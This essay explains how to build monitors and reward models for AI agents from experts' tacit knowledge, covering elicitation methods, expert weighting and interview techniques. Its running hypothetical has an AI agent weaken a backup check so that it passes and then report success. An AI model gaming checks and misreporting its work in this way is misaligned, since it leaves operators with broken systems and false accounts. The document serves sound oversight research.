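# Building monitors and reward models for AI from experts' tacit knowledge

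## What tacit expert knowledge is and what a monitor needs from it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. Much of what specialists know about how AI systems behave is tacit, which makes it hard for a developer to build software that applies the same judgement to thousands of cases no specialist will read. That software is usually either a monitor, which reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags those that need attention, or a reward model, which scores the system's outputs so that training can favour the higher-scoring ones.

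Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using tools, to repair its failing nightly backup. The agent reads the logs, edits a configuration file, runs the backup again and reports that everything passes. A systems engineer reads the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps, including its tool calls and their results, and says that something is wrong. When a colleague asks what, the engineer can only say that the agent got there too easily. Every command was within the agent's permissions. On a third reading, the engineer notices that the agent opened the script that checks the backups before it had looked at the backup job, and that every later edit changed only what that script reads, so the backup was still broken and the check could no longer detect it.

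The order in which the agent opened two files is a cue, an observable sign that an expert uses in reaching a judgement. Once someone writes it down for others to apply, it becomes an indicator, and a programmer could build a monitor that detects it. But the engineer made the judgement first and found the cue only later, with effort, when looking for a reason. The file order may not have been what struck the engineer on the first reading.

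### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example is recognizing a face. People can pick out one they know from a million others, usually without knowing how.

Polanyi (1966) also proposes a mechanism in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*. A person recognises something by relying on many clues while attending to the whole they form. Polanyi calls awareness of the clues subsidiary and awareness of the whole focal. Some clues cannot be experienced at all, such as the eye-muscle contractions that help us judge distance. Others are at the edge of attention, and the person could choose to focus on them. This difference matters for elicitation, meaning any structured procedure for getting knowledge or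 judgements out of a person. A patient interviewer may be able to recover clues at the edge of attention, probably including the engineer's file order, but questioning cannot recover clues the person never experiences.

Focusing on individual clues can also disrupt the skill or judgment that relies on them. Polanyi notes that a pianist who concentrates on their fingers can become unable to play, and that a word repeated often enough loses its meaning. An expert who has to justify every line of a trajectory may likewise lose their sense of what was wrong with it as a whole.

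People can even acquire knowledge without finding out what they have learned. Polanyi cites an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, yet they could not pick the syllables out under questioning. (Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for some years and then confirmed it.)

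Experts can pass tacit knowledge on to other people. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see anything in a lung X-ray. Their teachers supply cases and corrections, but the students have to find the pattern themselves. This is encouraging for anyone building a monitor, because a program that learns from labelled examples gets much the same kind of instruction. The expert has to judge the cases correctly but doesn't have to explain them.

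### What can be written down

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides what Polanyi called tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from writing it down.

Collins's *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* describes relational tacit knowledge as tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping it secret, or the person who knows it doesn't realize that anyone else needs to be told. For example, the engineer may know that nobody on this team changes the checking scripts without asking first. No document mentions this because everyone on the team knows it, but a single good question would get the engineer to state it.

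Somatic tacit knowledge lies in what bodies and brains can do, and the usual example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi's rule for staying upright is to steer into the fall along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of imbalance. The rule doesn't help a cyclist. Collins points out that a robot with faster reactions might manage to ride by it, and concludes that this part of cycling is less tacit than it looked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins, objects that the robot's success would show something about the task but nothing about what the cyclist knows. The objection seems fair as philosophy, but it needn't concern someone building a monitor, who wants the task done and can use a rule that no human expert could follow.

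Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people pick it up by living and working in that group. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can do much of the baking, but they can't judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. The engineer has to make a similar judgement about when a sensible workaround becomes cheating the check. A team can write down its past rulings, but the next workaround will differ from all of them, so someone who shares the team's standards has to decide.

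Collins holds that people could in principle make the relational and somatic kinds explicit, but not the collective kind, at least "as far as we can foresee", which he adds to leave room for a future science of the social. In practice, all three kinds feel alike to the expert and usually occur together. When an expert says "I just know", the unstated part may be a fact that takes ten seconds to state or a standard that nobody can state, and the interviewer cannot tell which without trying to get it stated. For judgements of quality, the part that resists writing seems to be real and measurable. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models given written criteria predicted people's preferences less well than models trained on the examples themselves, though they do not go as far as calling the difference tacit knowledge.

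Expert practice can also depend on details whose importance no practitioner knows. In the 1970s Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who already had the knowledge. Some of them built in a short top lead because the model they were copying had one, without knowing that the lead's inductance mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* doubts that copying such a detail unknowingly counts as knowledge. An interview would have missed the lead's importance, but a close look at the working lasers could have revealed it.

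### Why experts' reasons can be wrong

A fluent but mistaken explanation is harder to notice than silence, and psychologists have known for decades that people readily produce such explanations. In the best-known experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually all of them denied that it had played a part.

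Another of their studies comes closer to what an expert reviewer does. Students watched an interview with a teacher who behaved either warmly or coldly, then rated the teacher's appearance, mannerisms and accent, which were essentially the same in both versions. Those who saw the cold version rated all three as irritating and said these traits had made them like the teacher less, when in fact disliking the teacher had made the traits seem irritating. Similarly, an engineer who already dislikes a trajectory could find its file names clumsy and cite them as the reason for the dislike.

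Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions from shared theories about what usually causes what. Their best evidence is that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment guessed much the same influences as the participants reported. On this account, people get their reasons right only when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible. This makes elicitation less useful, because a developer would have thought of the conspicuous and plausible cues anyway.

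The authors concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their experiments do not show that people could never report accurately. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, argues that the study tested the wrong thing, because introspection is about the decision process itself and position was a cause of that process. This may be a good defense of introspection, but a monitor needs information about the causes of the process.

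Newer evidence is more favourable to self-report. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then said how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films. Participants also reported their weights more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices, so they were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. Around half of the people in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high without them (0.75 and 0.82).

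These were consumer choices, and the researchers supplied the list of attributes, whereas an engineer comparing trajectories isn't given a list of what varies between them. Together, the two bodies of work suggest that experts can say fairly well how much a named cue influenced their decisions, but that their answers to an open "why?" should be trusted less. In both cases, an expert's stated reason is a hypothesis that a developer can test against the expert's decisions.

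### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

AI researchers met this problem from the 1970s, when they built expert systems. These programs reproduced a specialist's reasoning, for instance in medical diagnosis, using rules that knowledge engineers drew from interviews with specialists. Getting the rules turned out to be one of the hardest parts, and this difficulty became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Learning Linear Causal Models*, a textbook chapter that traces the idea to Edward Feigenbaum in 1977, adds that for many tasks there is no human expert to interview. *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge* (Stefik and Conway, 1982) points out that the usual method assumed that the knowledge exists and that one can find an expert who has it and can articulate it. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents, because nobody has decades of practice in reading their trajectories,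 and those who are good at it often can't say what they look for. Machine learning has since offered a way around the second assumption, because a program can learn from an expert's verdicts without the rules behind them, but the knowledge still has to exist.

### Monitors, reward models and their errors

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, and a monitor is a classifier whose main categories are "needs attention" and "does not". A developer can train a monitor directly on cases that experts have labelled, or start from a rubric, a written list of criteria that a reader can check separately against a case. An LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to apply a rubric or policy, can then check each case.

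Four terms describe how well a monitor works. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trajectories contain the behaviour of interest, and the monitor flags 80 trajectories, 40 of them correctly.

- The base rate, the share of all cases in which the behaviour occurs, is 50 in 1,000, or 5%.
- Recall, the share of the bad cases that the monitor catches, is 40 out of 50, or 80%.
- A false positive is a harmless case that the monitor flags. Here there are 40.
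- Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 40 out of 80, or 50%. It tends to fall as the behaviour gets rarer, even if the monitor itself stays the same.

A monitor doesn't change the AI system. It flags cases for a human reviewer or stops an action before it takes effect, and a mistake wastes some of the reviewer's time or lets one bad case through. A reward model does change the system, because training pushes it towards whatever scores well. A monitor that misses the trick with the checking script leaves one company with a broken backup, but a reward model that gives the trick a high score teaches the agent to do it again. Experts also contribute different judgments, since they separate acceptable cases from unacceptable ones for a monitor but rank outputs for a reward model, even when all the outputs are acceptable.

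In both uses, the expert's verdicts give little information about the thinking behind them. *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* (Yuan, 2026) makes this criticism of methods that learn from demonstrations and feedback, since similar actions can come from different reasoning. The argument is conceptual and has no data to support it, but the concern is sensible. Two engineers may flag the same trajectory for unrelated reasons and then disagree about the next one.

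### Measuring whether experts agree

Before training a classifier on experts' labels, it makes sense to check whether the experts agree with each other. The simplest measure is the share of cases they label the same way, but this overstates their agreement because it includes matches that happen by chance. Two people who each flag 5% of cases at random will agree about 90% of the time, because both leave nearly every case unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the level expected by chance.

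Say that two experts label the same 100 transcripts:

| | Expert B flags | Expert B clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A flags | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Expert A clears | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 transcripts, so the observed agreement is 0.85. For the chance level, imagine that each expert keeps the same overall rate of flagging but picks the transcripts at random. Both would then flag 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of them and both would clear 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, which makes 0.60 in all. Kappa is the agreement gained over chance, divided by the most that anyone could gain:

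κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

The experts' agreement is five-eighths of the way from chance to perfect. Their disagreements also affect a monitor's test results. If the monitor copied expert A exactly and expert B graded it, B would still mark 15 of its 100 verdicts as wrong. A high kappa does not show that the experts are right, since two people who make the same mistakes agree perfectly.

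### The order of the work

A team first chooses its experts and decides how to combine their judgements. It interviews them about the cues they use, infers further rules from their decisions and selects cases for them to label. It then uses the results to build a monitor or a reward model, deciding which features to design by hand and which to learn from data. The team tests the result before relying on it, and revises it as the AI system and the experts' standards change.

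## Choosing experts and combining their judgements

### Whether there is expertise to elicit

Confidence feels the same whether or not an expert's intuition is reliable, so a team needs another way to decide whose intuitions to build on. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting them. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Klein had spent much of his career studying the good snap decisions of fire commanders and Kahneman had spent his documenting errors of judgement, and they agreed on these conditions despite expecting to disagree. A fire commander's unease is worth acting on because a burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses. It is worth much more than a trader's unease, since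 a share price already reflects any public sign of where it is heading.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and they kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was spreading the disease. Something similar could happen if a team stops every AI agent that a reviewer flags and records each case as a caught incident. The reviewer's record would look excellent even though nobody had checked whether the flags were correct.

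Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, looked for the properties of tasks at which experts do well. Livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters were among the good performers, while stockbrokers, court judges and personnel selectors were among the poor ones. Several of the properties separate two jobs that a developer might give to experts:

| Experts do better when | Clinician judging medical advice | Reviewer judging an agent's intent |
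|---|---|---|
| the material holds still | Diseases change slowly | A new model may behave differently |
| they judge things, not behaviour | Mostly physical illness | Behaviour |
| the task repeats | The same complaints recur | Clear cases of bad intent are rare |
| feedback is available | Patients recover or return | Almost none |
| objective analysis is possible | Trials and guidelines exist | No accepted test of intent |

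A clinician may be a good judge of some parts of a chatbot's reply and not others. Years of practice have shown the clinician which treatments work, but perhaps not how a worried person responds to three paragraphs from a chatbot. Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Their example is auditors, who can be reliable on accounts receivable and much less so on signs of fraud.

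A team should therefore choose the question as well as the expert. The systems engineer with the broken backup has had years of feedback on whether a check still detects faults, but almost none on whether an AI agent meant to deceive anyone. The team would do better to ask the engineer "Did this edit weaken the check?" than "Was the agent cheating?". If it needs judgements of intent, it can try to create the missing feedback by instructing a model to sabotage some tasks, mixing those trajectories with honest ones and telling reviewers the answer after each verdict. However, reviewers may learn the signs of instructed sabotage, which may differ from the signs of sabotage that a model attempts without being told to.

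### How projects choose and involve experts

Machine-learning projects are often vague about who counts as an expert. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 papers on building machine-learning systems, which they found by searching titles for phrases like "domain expert". Of these, 51 gave no explicit criteria. In one paper, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Where papers did give a basis, it was usually a job or a qualification, and less often experience of the work.

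In the reviewed papers, experts most often supplied data, such as labels, or answered factual questions. They helped decide what the system should predict in only four papers. This is unfortunate, because an expert who joins after the team has fixed the categories can't point out that the categories are wrong.

In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed one team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise university teachers. The team couldn't record real consultations without damaging the trust they depend on, so it paid 18 teaching experts to answer a simulated instructor and collected over 130 dialogues. It also ran three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to improve the criteria for an LLM judge. The experts could see where the judge's scores differed from their own, but they couldn't change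 a criterion and see how the scores changed, and their edits stayed small. The team then asked experts to rate whole conversations against the criteria, but this was so tedious that the developers took over. Some experts also worried about giving their expertise away. This was one small team at one university, but a plan that needs experts to read long trajectories for weeks would probably run into the same problems.

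Credentials and years of service only weakly predict who will judge best, which is a reason to test candidates on cases with known answers. The company Forum AI, for instance, gives every candidate calibration exercises before they join a panel. Professional standing doesn't guarantee good estimates of uncertainty. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 professional studies were statistically accurate, meaning that the true values fell inside their stated ranges about as often as they had said.

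### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

When experts discuss a question as a group, senior or talkative people tend to sway the others. Researchers in risk analysis have developed several procedures to limit this. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, describe general agreement that structured group work reduces bias, but continuing disagreement about how to combine the answers.

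The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. A facilitator sends them all the same question, and they answer anonymously, giving their reasons. The facilitator then circulates a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can revise their answers without having to back down in public. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing. Experts may move towards the middle answer without being persuaded that it is right, so convergence is poor evidence of accuracy.

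In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts discuss their estimates without negotiating a shared answer. Each expert studies the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. The group then sees all the estimates without names and discusses why they differ. The discussion often reveals that two people had read the question differently. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these arithmetically, usually with equal weights.

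SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, aims for agreement among experts. The experts first write down their own probability judgements, and a facilitator turns each expert's judgements into a curve that the group can inspect. After discussing their differences, the experts agree on a single curve to represent what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. They can do this without giving up their own opinions.

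IDEA seems the easiest to adapt for labelling trajectories. Each expert would privately estimate the probability that an agent weakened a check, hear the others' reasons and then give a second estimate. This is too slow for thousands of cases, but it suits a gold set, the smaller collection of cases with agreed expert labels that a team uses to calibrate or test a classifier.

### Cooke's classical model

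Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who have performed better on a test. The test consists of seed questions from the experts' own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. A seed question here might be "In what percentage of last month's runs did the agent edit a test file?" For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, and the true answer should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

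The calibration score measures how well the results fit those percentages. If *N* is the number of seed questions, *s* the share of true answers that fell into a bin and *p* the share that should have, the analyst computes

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

over the four bins. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by bad luck, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means a close fit.

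An expert could be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. The score for each question is Σ p ln(p/r), where *r* is the fraction of the plausible range that a bin covers. The analyst then averages the scores over the questions. If the plausible range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16, and one who answers 10, 30 and 70 scores 0.29.

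An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Say that three experts answer ten seed questions and the cut-off is 0.05:

| Expert | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
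| C | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 0 |

For expert A, T = 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)) ≈ 0.89, which gives the calibration score of 0.83. Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true answers fell outside them, and the narrowness can't make up for that. (In practice the analyst doesn't pick the cut-off by hand but chooses the one at which the combined forecast itself scores best on the seed questions.)

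The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' whole probability distributions. A common mistake is to average the limits of their ranges instead. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the limits produces a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Similarly, if one expert scores an output 1 and another scores it 9, a reward model trained on the average learns a score of 5, which neither expert gave.

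### Whether weighting beats a plain average

Performance weighting nearly always beats equal weighting on the seed questions used to set the weights. This is weak evidence in its favour, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out about the early comparisons, because the weights are tested on the same answers used to set them. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, instead removed one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights without it and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended this approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights in one analysis and none in a larger one.

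Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin has come up heads and tails equally often. If experts are weighted by how well their forecasts fit the flips, each gets half the weight. Remove one tail, and the first expert fits the remaining flips four times as well as the second and gets four-fifths of the weight. The combined probability of tails on the removed flip falls from 0.5 to 0.32, only because that flip was removed. This is a good objection, and it applies most strongly when there are few seed questions.

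Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set experts' weights using 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every possible split. Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, and Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later raised the count to 42 of 49. The gain came from narrower ranges, as average calibration on the held-out questions was slightly worse with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). Whether performance weighting is better therefore depends on how much the user values narrow ranges.

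Bolger and Rowe doubt that ten seed questions can measure an expert at all. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports their estimate that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 takes 1,546 judgements. Cooke (2015) replies in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* that they ignored a large body of public data on experts' performance. Later data count against the idea that experts differ only by luck. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, the shuffled panels did not reproduce the differences between good and bad experts found in the real panels.

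Seed questions that are related to one another cause a separate problem. If ten questions all concern the same agent in the same week, one odd week can make every expert look wrong on most of them. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering related questions. A test that should have rejected 5% of these experts rejected up to 68%. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three real studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

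Cooke has a stake in the method and co-wrote the strongest evidence for it, though the underlying data are public. Elaborate weights seem hard to justify for a monitor. Labellers mostly give verdicts rather than ranges, so how narrow their ranges are matters less, and an expert who estimates percentages well may still misjudge single trajectories. A sensible default is to test candidates on trajectories with known answers, drop those who clearly fail and weight the rest equally.

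### Telling noise from real disagreement

When two experts label the same trajectory differently, they may hold different standards, or one of them may have been tired. Kahneman and Klein note that people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. A team can measure this inconsistency by adding repeated cases to the queue without telling the experts. The repeats should come days or weeks after the originals, because an expert who remembers a case will copy the old answer and seem more consistent than they are.

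Suppose that two experts each contradict themselves on 10% of the repeats. If they share the same standards and differ only through random slips, they should also contradict each other on about 10% of cases. If they actually differ on 30%, noise cannot explain the rest. Let *d* be the share of cases on which their settled views differ. They will disagree on 90% of those cases, since slips occasionally bring them together by accident, and on 10% of the others:

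0.9d + 0.1(1 − d) = 0.3, so d = 0.25

Their settled views differ on about a quarter of the cases. This estimate is rough because it assumes that slips are equally likely on every case, when they probably cluster on borderline ones. If nearly all the verdicts an expert changes become stricter the second time, the expert's standard has moved, so the changes shouldn't be treated as random.

Collecting more labels per case will average out noise, but it won't resolve a difference in standards. With more than two experts, it also helps to compare the labels of every pair. An expert who disagrees with everyone else may have misread the instructions or may have noticed something the others missed, and the team has to ask which. If the experts form two groups that agree internally but not with each other, the groups have usually understood the concept in different ways.

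### When disagreement persists

The quickest remedy is adjudication, in which a senior expert reads the case and decides. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), the adjudicator settles each disputed label. The team also looks for patterns in the disputes, since repeated trouble with one standard often means that its definition is ambiguous, and then rewrites the definition. Adjudication gives consistent labels, but on hard cases a monitor that matches them has learned one person's view.

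When reasonable experts differ deeply on a case, Goldfarb and colleagues consult a larger group and, if that fails, take a majority vote. Voting is easy and reduces noise well, but it works badly when some experts know more about the case than others. If four generalists clear a trajectory and the only security specialist flags it, a majority vote discards the most informative label.

A team can also keep the distribution of labels. If three of five experts flag a case, its label becomes 0.6, and the monitor learns to predict what share of experts would object. The developers can then choose what share should trigger a review, and change that threshold later without relabelling. A reward model can also penalise a contested output less than one that every expert rejected. This method requires several labels per case, and a 0.6 caused by careless labelling looks the same as one caused by real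 disagreement, so the team has to use the hidden repeats to check for carelessness first.

Experts sometimes disagree because they are answering different questions. One engineer might flag every trajectory in which the agent edited a checking script, while another clears those in which the user had asked for the script to be fixed. A vote would hide the reason for this disagreement. The team can instead ask each engineer to label separately whether the edit weakened the check and whether the user authorised it. The engineers may then agree on both labels, and the developers can decide once, as a matter of policy, whether to flag edits that are authorised but harmful, and write that decision down.

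## Interviewing experts to bring out the cues they use

Asking experts what rules they use to judge trajectories usually produces a short list that the developer could have written alone. The systems engineer might say that an agent should stay within its permissions, fix the cause of a fault and report honestly. These are good rules, but a monitor built from them would probably have missed the broken backup. The question leads experts to offer the plausible theories that Nisbett and Wilson described. It also gives them no case to react to, and much of what they know comes to mind only when they have one in front of them.

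Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods that start from cases. An analyst studies how experts do a task and records their decisions and the cues behind them, as well as the visible steps. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) groups the techniques by whether the analyst watches experts do their usual work, interviews them or sets them an artificial task such as sorting cards.

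### How much experts leave out

The best figures on what experts omit come from surgery, where researchers can compare a surgeon's description of a procedure with a list of its steps. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think out loud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer later went through the film with each surgeon, asking about the decisions they had made. From these interviews the researchers drew up a list of 26 essential steps and 16 decision points, such as judging how hard one can push without causing harm. (The paper's text gives 14 decision points, but its appendix lists 16.) They then checked how much of the list each surgeon had covered while teaching:

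| | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Sullivan's group found much the same with cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut in the neck that lets a patient breathe. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), three experts teaching the procedure left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. When they described it again at the start of an interview, they covered 20 of the 46 steps without prompting and 31 with it. A third of the steps were still missing after prompting, which is a good reason to interview more than one expert.

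In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons about an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged vessel. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. A structured interview with one randomly chosen surgeon produced a more accurate and complete description than several surgeons' unaided descriptions. Because only one surgeon was interviewed this way, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the surgeon.

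The three studies are small, and their lists of steps came from the same kind of interview that the researchers were recommending. Any decision that no surgeon could state even under questioning would be missing from the lists, so the true share of unspoken decisions may be higher. Reading a trajectory also differs from operating on a patient. Still, the experts in all three studies left out more than half of the decisions, and a monitor needs the decisions more than the steps.

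### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud session, the expert reads an unfamiliar trajectory and says whatever comes to mind. The interviewer says almost nothing except "keep talking" when the expert goes quiet. The interviewer doesn't ask why, because that encourages the expert to construct explanations. An analyst then transcribes the recording, splits it into short statements, and marks each cue and the point in the trajectory where the expert mentioned it.

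Having an expert think aloud while reading shows what they look at, in what order, and what they skip. A remark like "Hang on, why is it in that directory?" is worth following up even if the expert has forgotten it by the end. But transcribing and coding the recordings takes hours, and experts often fall silent at the most interesting moments, either because the reading gets hard or because they recognised something too quickly to put into words.

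Data scientists have reached similar methods on their own. Park, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists*, interviewed four who built language-processing models. One had watched experts label documents line by line. Another had tried this with legal experts, but their explanations assumed too much background knowledge, so he or she asked them to change a document just enough to change its label, and then discussed why. The same method works for trajectories. If asked for the smallest change that would make the backup repair acceptable, the engineer might say, "It should have restored one file from the new backup." This answer reveals a cue that the engineer might never have offered as a rule.

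### The critical decision method

The critical decision method is an interview about one real incident in which the expert's judgement mattered. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* describes how Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988 with fireground commanders, for the US Army Research Institute. The interviewer and the expert go through the incident several times, and each pass has a different purpose:

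1. The expert chooses an incident that was out of the ordinary and tells it from beginning to end. The interviewer listens and then retells it, so that the expert can correct mistakes.
2. They build a timeline together and mark the points at which the expert's understanding changed or the expert could have acted differently. For the backup repair, one such point is the moment when the engineer first felt that the agent had got there too easily.
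3. At each of these points, the interviewer asks about details: what the expert was seeing, what it reminded them of, what they expected to happen next and what they were trying to achieve. The engineer might say, "I expected it to open the backup job, and it never did."
4. The interviewer changes the facts. Would a new employee have noticed? What if the agent had opened the backup job first and then edited the same file?

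An interview usually takes an hour or two and yields both cues and the circumstances in which they matter. The third pass is especially good at finding expected events that didn't happen. Experts rarely mention these unprompted, and a programmer reading the log would have no reason to look for them. The main weakness is that interviews rely on memory, and people tidy up their stories once they know how things ended. With AI trajectories, unlike fires, the interviewer can check the expert's account against a complete record.

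The method is also hard to learn. Commoncog's *An Easier Method for Extracting Tacit Knowledge* recommends applied cognitive task analysis, a simpler version that Laura Militello and Robert Hutton published in 1998, accepting that it would find less than the full method. The interviewer first asks the expert to divide the task into three to six steps and say which ones need difficult judgement. For those steps, the interviewer asks for examples of particular kinds of skill, such as a time when something "popped out" that others had missed. The expert then works through a challenging simulated case, and the interviewer asks about each event in it. The interviewer puts the answers from several experts into one table, where gaps and contradictions are easier to see. Militello and Hutton tested the simpler version by teaching it to graduate students, who interviewed fire commanders and naval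 electronic warfare specialists and used the answers to revise training courses.

Analysis takes more time than the interviews. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that their colonoscopy study took about 30 hours, and cite a rule of thumb of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of focused expertise. Larger projects also have to keep their interviewers consistent. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, describes this as one of the practical difficulties they met when a team at several sites interviewed 102 anaesthesiologists after simulated emergencies.

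### What neonatal nurses knew about infection

The best-known success of the critical decision method is a study of nurses who care for premature babies. Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, can kill such a baby within hours, and experienced nurses sometimes recognised it before laboratory tests detected it. When people asked how they knew, the nurses tended to say it was intuition or the baby just looked wrong.

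In *Critical decision method* (1993), Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed 17 nurses who averaged 13 years in nursing and about eight in neonatal intensive care. Each nurse recalled incidents from their practice, first without prompting and then in response to detailed questions. The unprompted accounts left out many cues or mentioned them only in general terms. The questions brought out specific signs that another nurse could look for. According to the grant summary on Grantome, the original plan was to gather the answers into a "Nursing Decision Profile" and have highly experienced and novice nurses evaluate it.

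The researchers collected 70 cues and searched the medical and nursing literature for each one, but could not find 25 of them. These included poor muscle tone, swelling, slow clotting and what nurses called "sick" eyes. In *Sources of Power*, Klein adds that some signs were the reverse of those in adults. An adult with an infection often becomes irritable, but a premature baby becomes less irritable. An experienced nurse will worry if a baby who has always cried when lifted onto the scales one day doesn't cry.

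This study is encouraging for people who want to build monitors. The nurses had called their judgment intuition, but a few hours of good questions drew out signs that could go into a training course. However, interviews about remembered cases of sepsis don't show how many healthy babies also had poor muscle tone. A developer needs that number to estimate a monitor's precision, so cues from such interviews still need testing on ordinary cases.

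A cue may also mean little on its own. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the method with 14 experienced and five less experienced nurses to study a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40% of the babies who get it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system, and nurses have to notice when several minor ones occur together. An interviewer who records each sign separately can miss the combination that mattered, so it helps to ask which other signs were present and whether the expert would have worried without them.

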